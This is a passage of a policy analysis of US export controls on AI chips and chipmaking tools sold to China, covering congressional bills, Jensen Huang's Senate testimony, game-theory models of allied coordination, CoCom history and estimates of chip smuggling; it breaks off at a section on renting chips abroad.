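The money is a weak reason to allow the sales. Even if the 25% fee had applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's recent quarterly sales to China, it would have raised only $600 million for the quarter, while the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. The fee probably matters more as a justification, because it lets the president present a concession to Nvidia as income for taxpayers. It also makes later tightening slightly harder, since any official who wants to stop the sales has to explain the lost revenue.

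In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and it was dropped from that year's defence bill. According to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), the January rule adopted the bill's core principles. Exporters must now certify that American buyers won't wait longer. But the bureau can remove that requirement on its own, which it could not do if Congress had made it law.

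### Why companies can resist the controls

Bloomfield and Gordon, who teach law at Fordham and Vanderbilt, think the reversals have a deeper cause than Trump's inconsistency. During the Cold War, American controls on sales to the Soviet bloc and China were broad and stable, and companies had almost no power to weaken them because they depended on Washington for money. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and business paid for 33%. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production.

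By 2024 business paid for 75% of US research and development and the federal government for 19%. Federal purchases make up less than 1% of sales at Micron, Microsoft, Qualcomm and several other large technology companies. Nvidia reports no revenue from direct federal contracts, though it may have some classified ones. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the heads of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla went with him. Bloomfield and Gordon point out that Washington was trying to enlist these executives against China while they were lobbying to sell to China.

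They describe the controls as a tax on the companies the United States relies on for its lead. They cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls reduced American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. That one-off fall in share prices reflects profits investors expected the companies to lose over many years, and perhaps some fear of further controls. The loss is small beside Nvidia's value, which passed $5 trillion in October 2025, but easily large enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

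Bloomfield and Gordon argue that the result combines the disadvantages of strict and lax controls. China stockpiles equipment and rents chips during the lax periods, while American companies can't plan around a market that may close at any time. The brief control on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was an extreme case because it stopped sales everywhere, not just in China.

Qualcomm made almost half its 2025 sales to companies based in China, but it mainly sells phone chips, which the AI chip rules don't cover, so it has more reason to fear Chinese retaliation than to fight those rules. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, partly because Beijing has kept most H200s out. Strict controls now cost Nvidia less than they did in 2022, so it has less reason to resist them. Beijing's import limits may therefore have made it easier for Congress to pass a ban.

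### Paying companies to accept them

Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would give companies less reason to fight the controls and replace some of the research funding they lose.

The example above shows how large the credit would have to be. Suppose the companies receive a credit of T, which costs taxpayers the same amount. The president then values the control at 8 − b(10 − T).

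| Extra weight on companies' losses (b) | Control's value to the president without a credit | Smallest credit that keeps the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | None |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −12 | 6 |
| 4 | −32 | 8 |

A credit worth a fifth of the companies' losses is enough when they have moderate influence, but taxpayers must cover most of the loss when the companies have a lot of influence. The credit also has to end if the control does, or companies could take the money and continue lobbying for sales to China.

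One objection is that losing Chinese buyers should hardly hurt Nvidia's research, because chip factories are already running at full capacity. If Nvidia can sell every chip it gets, the loss may lower its prices but not its output. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but they point out that companies plan research years ahead and cite a large body of economic evidence that companies with bigger markets invest more in it. This is a good answer if Nvidia expects the shortage to end, but it is less convincing if demand for AI chips stays ahead of supply for the rest of the decade.

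Another objection is that nobody owes some of the world's richest companies compensation for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this has some force, but they think controls that weaken American research defeat their own purpose. They add that past research subsidies show the government can aim credits at research spending rather than at profits in general.

Even a generous credit might not win Nvidia's support, because the company wants more than this year's sales. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, and a research credit doesn't replace a lost generation of Chinese developers. If Nvidia places a high value on keeping those developers, the control harms it far more than the lost profit alone would,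 and the credit would have to be that much larger.

### What each country's institutions make easy

The proposal would also require Washington to do something it usually avoids. Bradford, Li and Waxman argued in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) that laws, constitutions and relations between government and business shape each side's strategy as much as outside threats do. They predicted that the United States would keep favouring executive-led export controls over large-scale industrial policy, while China would keep relying on state-led investment. They expected the European Union to depend largely on its member countries' measures while trying to build a common strategy.

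Events since then mostly support the American part of the prediction. The executive branch made every decision on the H20 and H200, and later wrote the remote-access rule. Congress would have to pass a tax credit and provide the money to pay for it. It has done something similar before, in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave chipmakers grants and a tax credit for building factories in the United States. But an official can issue a control in a day, while the compensation might take years.

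China has conflicting interests at home too. ByteDance and Alibaba want Nvidia's chips, and Huawei benefits when they can't get them. Yet the buyers had to accept strict import limits in 2026, even as the price of an H200 server tripled. American companies facing a similar loss got the H20 ban reversed within months. In the example's terms, Beijing seems to give its companies' losses a much smaller b when they conflict with its plans for domestic chips.

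This makes it easier for China to keep a costly policy in place, but not necessarily to commit to one. Chinese companies have little power to force Xi to reverse a policy, but no independent legislature could stop him from reversing it himself. He is therefore not in the position of Schelling's president, who can't concede because Congress has fixed the policy by law.

Bradford and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They think domestic political and commercial pressures restrain the technology contest, and that this explains why periods of escalation alternate with calmer ones. The H20 and H200 decisions fit that description. By late 2026, though, much of the domestic pressure in Washington was for stricter controls.

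### The bills in Congress

Three bills would put chip controls into law.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Has the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, mostly by companies in allied countries |

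The AI Overwatch Act also sets conditions for weaker chips such as the H200. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the export won't reduce American supply, break existing rules on users or help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. The department would also have to license each export separately.

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported its inclusion in the Senate version in July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. In late September,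 Nvidia and AMD were still trying to get the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He first signalled support for them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Six days later Banks announced that the act was in the defence bill. The act becomes law only if both chambers pass the bill's final text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

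### Huang before the Senate

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a hearing with Huang. Huang had recently left and then regained his post as chief executive amid reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. Lawmakers suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) describes the former executive as suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

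He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Senators from both parties were angry. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang raise profits at the expense of national security. When Huang defended selling older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it, the Republican Katie Britt called his position "totally unacceptable".

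Nvidia's public position had shifted by then. Banks reminded Huang of the company's campaign against his earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Nvidia expects no Chinese revenue and faces subpoenas, so it has good reason to stop opposing a ban. Its shift is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the Chinese market reopened.

President Trump was friendlier. He had called Huang twice while Huang was away from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important. The White House says it has consistently kept the most advanced chips for American companies. Lutnick is due before the committee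 on 17 December, and the senators have authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

### Whether a law would tie the president's hands

A law is harder to undo than a rule because more people have to agree. Suppose that in a given year the president, the House and the Senate each independently have an even chance of favouring looser controls. The president could then loosen a rule half the time, but all three would agree to change a law only one time in eight. Members of the same party tend to vote together, so the real difference is smaller but still considerable.

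The ban in the AI Overwatch Act would commit the United States to withholding Blackwell chips, because Trump could truthfully tell Beijing at a summit that he had no power to sell them. But he already refuses to sell them. He has reversed himself on weaker chips, and the act leaves most decisions about those to the executive branch. Officials would have to certify that an H200 sale is harmless, but they work for the president, who wants to approve it.

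Faisal reports that the act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for such chips, though Banks's list of the act's main provisions doesn't mention this. The power would probably be weak. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn such an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has a similar review period for arms sales and has never stopped a sale with a resolution of disapproval.

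The ban may also be short. If it takes effect around the end of 2026, the guaranteed 18 months end in mid-2028. By then Blackwell will be an older generation, and Huang's case for selling older chips will apply to it. A Chinese developer that can rent or stockpile enough hardware to last until then might wait. Congress could extend the ban in a later defence bill, and the analyst Nick Patience notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January promising vigorous oversight. But the bill gives companies a chance every year to get the ban removed.

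A commitment can also cause trouble if it locks in a control that Washington may need to suspend in a truce. In their truces so far, Washington and Beijing have kept their older restrictions and suspended their newest ones. A law against selling Blackwell fits that pattern, because China has gone without the best American chips since 2022. But the bureau restricted remote access only in November, and Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also targets it. If the act locks in that restriction and China lets its mineral ban return on 28 January, Trump could no longer suspend the restriction to get the minerals back. Beijing might then give way, knowing that Washington couldn't, or both sides might be stuck in the worst outcome of a game of chicken, with neither giving way.

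Congress could avoid this by letting the president waive the restriction in an emergency, but a broad waiver would give the decision back to the president, whom the law is supposed to bind. A narrower waiver might apply only during a certified shortage of minerals. That would leave room for a truce with China without letting the president lift the restriction as a favour to Nvidia, but Beijing would also learn that it could get the restriction waived by causing a shortage.

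## Whether allied suppliers keep to the same controls

Congress can forbid Nvidia from selling chips to China, but ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix answer first to other governments. If those governments let them sell products that American companies are barred from selling, China gets the goods and the American companies lose the orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, calls this the "worst of both worlds".

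The prisoner's dilemma predicts that the United States and China will keep restricting each other. It also predicts that the allied suppliers' shared controls will erode, because each supplier gains by selling to China.

### Five suppliers and one control

Suppose five countries can each supply China with the same chipmaking tool. A sale earns the seller 3, but it also strengthens China, which reduces the security of each of the five countries, including the seller, by 1.

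| Other suppliers that sell | This supplier sells | This supplier restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |

Whatever the others do, a supplier gains 2 by selling, because it earns 3 from the sale and bears only 1 of the harm. If all five sell, each earns 3 but suffers harm of 5, for a net of −2. If none sells, each gets 0. Restricting is now the cooperative move, the one each country wants the others to make.

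The five countries are unlikely to be harmed equally. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that rivalry with China threatens the United States more than its partners, while Europe and East Asia have more trade to lose. Suppose each sale harms the United States by 4 and each of the four allies by 0.25. The total harm is still 5, but the United States no longer wants to sell. If all four allies sell, each ends up with 2, which they prefer to the 0 they would get under a common control. The allies are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and Washington is asking them to give up a gain for its benefit.

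Some controls fail as soon as one supplier sells, because China needs only one. Suppose the first sale lowers each country's payoff by 5 and further sales do no more harm. A supplier that is the only one to sell now gains 3 and loses 5, so it restricts if it expects the other four to restrict. If another supplier is already selling, it loses the 5 either way, so it sells and gets −2 rather than −5. The game has two equilibria, one where nobody sells and one where everybody does, so it is a stag hunt.

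A supplier should then restrict only if it thinks the chance that all four others will restrict is above 60%. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 88% sure of each one, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.6. With sixteen other suppliers, it would have to be about 97% sure of each. If a lone seller can earn more than 5 by taking orders the others refuse, selling is the better choice whatever the others do, and the suppliers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

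CNAS, a Washington think tank, sees elements of both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma in how allies behave (2026). Restrictions work only if all the allies adopt them together, but no country wants to be the first to leave the Chinese market.

The number of suppliers varies by tool. ASML has a near-monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines, so the control on them holds as long as the Netherlands keeps it. Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in older lithography, and American and Japanese companies compete in much of the other equipment. Other exporters' equipment sales to China rose 66% after the American controls, which is roughly what would be expected in a prisoner's dilemma when one supplier restricts sales and the rest don't.

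### What CoCom did

Western governments faced the same problem in the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, seventeen by 1989, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. The members never formalized CoCom in a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

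According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists were fairly narrow. Members could ask for permission to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of these requests each year. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold machines for making precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too.

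The best-known violation became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. France later defended that equipment as only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Cooperation in a stag hunt breaks down in this way, when a supplier that was willing to restrict sales gives up after seeing another supplier sell.

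CoCom probably still delayed the Soviet Union. The Pentagon official who ran export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. But the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union's weak economy did more than CoCom to keep it behind. Soviet industry struggled to spread and improve the technology it obtained, which Chinese companies do much better.

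CoCom was also easier to sustain than today's controls. Its members belonged to military alliances against the same enemy, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the threat. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of their total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate. It has threatened to stop supplying rare earths to South Korea if South Korea sells equipment containing them to American military contractors.

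CoCom's decisions applied to every member at the same time. The United States now negotiates with one government after another, and Chinese companies use the delay to stock up on equipment that an ally hasn't yet restricted. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, can't prevent these delays because its 42 participating countries, including Russia, each decide what to license.

### What each ally controls

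The four most important allied suppliers restrict some sales to China, but not the same ones and not under the same kind of law.

| Supplier | Main chokepoint | Its own rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography | Licences for advanced machines | Older machines and servicing |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials | Licences for advanced tools | Chemicals and servicing |
| South Korea | Memory | No matching controls on China | Relies on American rules |
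| Taiwan | Chip fabrication | Licences for listed companies | Hidden customers |

The Netherlands and Japan introduced licensing for advanced chipmaking tools in 2023. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limits only "under significant duress". European governments don't like to name a target country in their rules, and Japan has also avoided mentioning China.

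The Dutch have a lot to lose from export controls, since Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer SMIC bought more of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines and used them to make Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, and later to make some chips with a more advanced process. When the US government criticised ASML for filling such orders, the Dutch government said it would stay out of the matter.

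A ban on new sales would leave SMIC with the machines it already owns, but a ban on servicing might gradually put them out of use. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers out of Chinese plants. ASML includes maintenance and software updates when it sells a machine, so it would have to break its contracts to stop providing them. Washington has also pressed Japan to restrict chipmaking chemicals, a large Japanese export, but Japan balked.

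South Korea matters most for high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main bottleneck. Chinese companies could buy this memory in huge volumes until the United States imposed controls on it in December 2024. Korean firms have cut their sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but Lind and Mastanduno found in 2025 that South Korea had enacted no matching export control laws. The control that hurts Huawei most therefore relies heavily on foreign companies obeying American law.

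In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply. This helps block sales to known customers, but a chip designer can still order through an unlisted company. Lind and Mastanduno cite interviews with students at Tsinghua University who could get round limits on American design software and have TSMC make the advanced chips they designed. They also find that South Korea and Taiwan fear Chinese retaliation and being drawn into a war between the United States and China.

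None of these governments has a rule comparable to the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch or Japanese licence officer can block an export from their own country, but has much less power than an American one over goods that pass through several countries.

### How stricter controls reward those who stay out

*Coalition Formation in Coercive Trade* (Wang, 2025) models what happens when only some suppliers restrict exports. One coalition enforces a control on exports to a target country, and another gets around it. Each chooses how much to export, and the price in the target country falls as total exports rise. A tighter control raises the enforcing coalition's cost per unit.

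For an example, let the price be 100 minus total exports, and let the circumventing coalition's cost be 40 per unit.

| | Loose control | Tight control |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing coalition's cost per unit | 10 | 40 |
| Enforcing coalition's exports | 40 | 20 |
| Circumventing coalition's exports | 10 | 20 |
| Price in the target country | 50 | 60 |
| Circumventing coalition's profit | 100 | 400 |

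The tight control partly works, because the target gets 40 units instead of 50 and pays a higher price. But the circumventing coalition replaces half of what the enforcing coalition withdraws, and its profit quadruples. With a demand curve like this one, it replaces half however much the control tightens, as long as both coalitions keep selling. An ally that hasn't matched the American rules belongs to the circumventing coalition even if it breaks no law, so each new American restriction can increase the profit that ally would give up by matching them.

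Wang then looks at a small country that imports the good and re-exports it to the target in secret. Its expected profit is

(1 − q)(p − p\*/β)M.

Here M is the amount the country re-exports, p is the price in the target, p\* is the world price, and q is the chance that the enforcing coalition catches the country. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the country hides its shipments better. Hiding them raises the cost of each unit but reduces the chance of detection, and re-exporting more increases that chance.

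The next table shows the country's most profitable plan if the world price is 10 and the chance of detection is 0.5β + 0.01M.

| Price in the target | Added chance of detection | Cost per unit, including hiding | Units re-exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 17.7 | 36 |
| 50 | None | 20.0 | 38 |
| 50 | 20 percentage points | 22.1 | 29 |

When a tighter control raises the price from 40 to 50, the country spends more on hiding its shipments and re-exports slightly more. If the enforcing coalition also gets better at catching these shipments, the country re-exports much less.

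Wang concludes that tighter controls increase re-exports when detection responds weakly to what the smuggler does, and reduce them when it responds strongly. The second claim doesn't seem to follow from the equations. If a country has already picked its most profitable plan, a higher price in the target country never leads it to ship less unless detection also improves. But the result on enforcement is sound, and it suggests that Washington would gain more from helping its allies enforce their existing rules than from tightening its own.

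### Persuasion, payment and extraterritorial rules

In the five-supplier dilemma, each ally gains a net 2 from selling. To persuade an ally not to sell, Washington has to convince it that a sale harms its security by more than 3, rather than the 1 it had assumed. A payment or a penalty only has to exceed 2.

Persuasion is more promising in a stag hunt, because allies already want the control to succeed and only need to know that the others will keep to it. The Biden administration relied heavily on persuasion, although it kept harsher measures in reserve. Persuasion works less well if allies suspect that Washington has other motives. CoCom's members objected when Washington tried to use its control lists to punish Soviet behaviour at home or in Poland. In 2025 Washington used chip controls to bargain for minerals, and in 2026 it began licensing H200 sales to China. The Dutch government could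 fairly object to ASML giving up sales in China while Nvidia can get licences to sell there.

The United States can offer allied suppliers exemptions instead of money in return for their cooperation. The Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to send restricted technology, except the most advanced, to their own factories in China. The waivers kept the companies and their governments cooperating but weakened the controls.

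Cash might work better where the harm is very unequal. In the example where the United States loses 4 from each sale and each ally loses 0.25, an ally gains 2.75 by selling. Washington could pay each of the four allies slightly more than that, about 11 in total, to avoid losing 16. The payments would have to stop if an ally started selling, and Congress would have to fund them every year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the proposed American law puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Compensation would have to cover only the lost profit on those sales, but that would still be a lot of money to give one of Europe's most valuable companies.

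Extraterritorial rules put little burden on Washington if the threat of using them is enough to make allied suppliers comply. They also apply broadly. Lind and Mastanduno cite the Rhodium Group's reading of the December 2024 rule, under which the United States can claim control over a foreign chipmaking tool if the plant that made it contains a single American chip.

Allies may refuse to comply. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts, and the embargo had little effect on the Soviet Union.

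Companies can also remove American parts from their products. In the satellite industry, US export rules encouraged foreign firms to do this, and American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. Replacing the American parts in lithography machines would probably take much longer. The threat should therefore work for some years, but each use gives foreign toolmakers another reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

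### What the MATCH Act asks of allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would turn this threat into a legal duty. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the first version, which would have banned sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies for further restrictions. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule.

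The bill's sponsor in the House, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, proposed a longer timetable in June. Under Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), American officials would have to

- identify, within 90 days, the chokepoint tools that China can't make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips;
- ask allies to control those tools throughout China, to presume denial for any sale of equipment or parts to those plants, and to require licences for servicing there;
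- certify to Congress within 240 days that every allied supplier has done this, or else impose American controls on exports from the countries that haven't.

The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies were taking concrete steps to comply. Washington could lift its controls on an ally that adopted controls of its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls. This rule is more forgiving than a grim trigger, because an ally can end the punishment by complying. The arrangement would expire after five years.

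The June version also contained a concession to South Korea and Taiwan. Its countrywide tool controls would exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, such as those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, says this version is softer than the original (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that suppliers are currently allowed to export to China. The House could vote on the bill that week.

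The Dutch government has lobbied against the act since June. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington trying to stop it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions.

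Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has an interest in protecting Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination and said there was no leakage from Europe's existing controls. He may be right about leakage, but the act mainly targets sales that European law allows.

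The act could help allies that would restrict sales if they trusted one another to do the same. A common deadline would bring them closer to acting together, as CoCom's members did, and each government could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice. The act would do less to persuade a government that sees little danger in the sales. That government might comply for as long as its companies needed American parts, or it might defy Washington, as European governments did over the pipeline. If it did, Washington would have to punish an ally or show that its threat was empty.

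With a deadline, Chinese buyers also know how long they have to buy. Under the June terms, they could have had up to 300 days to order machines that allied law still allowed. Baumgartner's text would require the Commerce Secretary to certify, before granting an extension, that it served national security despite the risk of further stockpiling.

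## How restricted chips still reach Chinese users

Before a control takes effect, Chinese buyers can stock up legally. Afterwards, they can still buy restricted chips from traders who divert them from other customers, or rent time on chips in data centres abroad. Even if every supplier country adopted the same controls, they would work only if traders and data centres obeyed them.

### When diversion pays

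Suppose a trader buys restricted chips for a customer in a third country and diverts them to China. The shipment earns the trader 20 if nobody detects the diversion and costs 100 if the authorities catch it. If the chance of detection is q, the trader's expected profit is

20(1 − q) − 100q = 20 − 120q.

Diversion is therefore worthwhile while q is below one in six, or about 17%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the cost. The table starts from an actual detection rate of 20%, which is just enough to deter the trader, and changes one factor at a time.

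| | Gain if undetected | Cost if caught | Diversion pays below | Actual chance of detection | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 17% | 20% | −4 |
| Higher price premium | 40 | 100 | 29% | 20% | 12 |
| Lower penalty | 20 | 50 | 29% | 20% | 6 |
| Fewer inspectors | 20 | 100 | 17% | 10% | 8 |

A higher premium or a lower penalty raises the threshold. Cutting the number of inspectors leaves the threshold at 17% but lowers the chance of detection below it.

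A stricter control can raise the premium by cutting the legal supply, as in Wang's model. This may have happened in 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20 from April to July. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in those months, and adds that demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the ban ended. But the ban can't explain all of this trade, because smugglers' customers most wanted Nvidia's B200, which is much faster than the H20.

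The authorities must also choose whether to inspect each shipment. Suppose an inspection costs them 5 and always reveals a diversion, while a diversion they miss does harm worth 50. Inspections would waste money if every trader obeyed, but every trader would divert if nobody inspected. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The authorities inspect one shipment in six, which leaves traders indifferent between diverting and obeying. Traders divert one shipment in ten, because the expected harm from skipping an inspection is then 5, the same as the cost of inspecting.

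If the premium doubles, the authorities have to inspect 29% of shipments to keep traders indifferent between diverting and complying, and the share of diverted shipments stays at one in ten. More inspections require more staff, and if the authorities can inspect only 20%, every trader does better by diverting.

### Penalties, prosecutions and budgets

According to Epoch AI, diverted chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value and prison sentences of up to 20 years for criminal convictions. Losing the chips and paying the largest civil fine would therefore cost a trader about three times the chips' value. Ignoring prison and the trader's other costs, diversion is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 14% at the lower resale price or 25% at the higher one.

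Nobody knows how likely a trader is to be caught. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Even a 25% chance would deter less than the calculation suggests, because investigators often learn of old shipments only when they catch a trader over a new one, and by then the trader may have profited several times. A front company abroad may also have no money left to pay a fine.

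The largest American prosecution described by Epoch AI involves Supermicro, a California server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. A much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100 chips.

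Other allegations come from journalists. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that senators asked Jensen Huang about, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024, which had to cover writing and enforcing the rules for every controlled product. A 50% premium on the chips in the Supermicro case would come to $1.25 billion, more than six times that budget. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so American officials have to stop a shipment before it reaches China or find somebody outside China to punish.

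### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate is about a third of the compute in China, but only 3% of the world's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends:

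- For diversion, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for false allegations and failed deliveries, then increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
- For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers. The median was 700,000.

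The two medians are fairly close, but the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom. The diversion estimate also relies heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list. Courts had not tested either allegation when the estimate appeared in April 2026.

Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less time. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it warned that the data were probably unreliable. It combined the listings with press reports to estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended this estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch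 AI modelled its resale estimate on the one from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026. SemiAnalysis based its estimate partly on private sources and published no margin of error.

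Trade statistics are the public part of the evidence. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too much for ordinary servers. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The gap between Chinese and Taiwanese records is weaker evidence. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, but that isn't suspicious in itself, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first.

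Epoch AI found a smaller mismatch in the data for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Both analyses indicate that large-scale smuggling through Southeast Asia is likely, but customs records don't show which chips were in a server or whether a particular sale broke the law.

### Renting chips abroad

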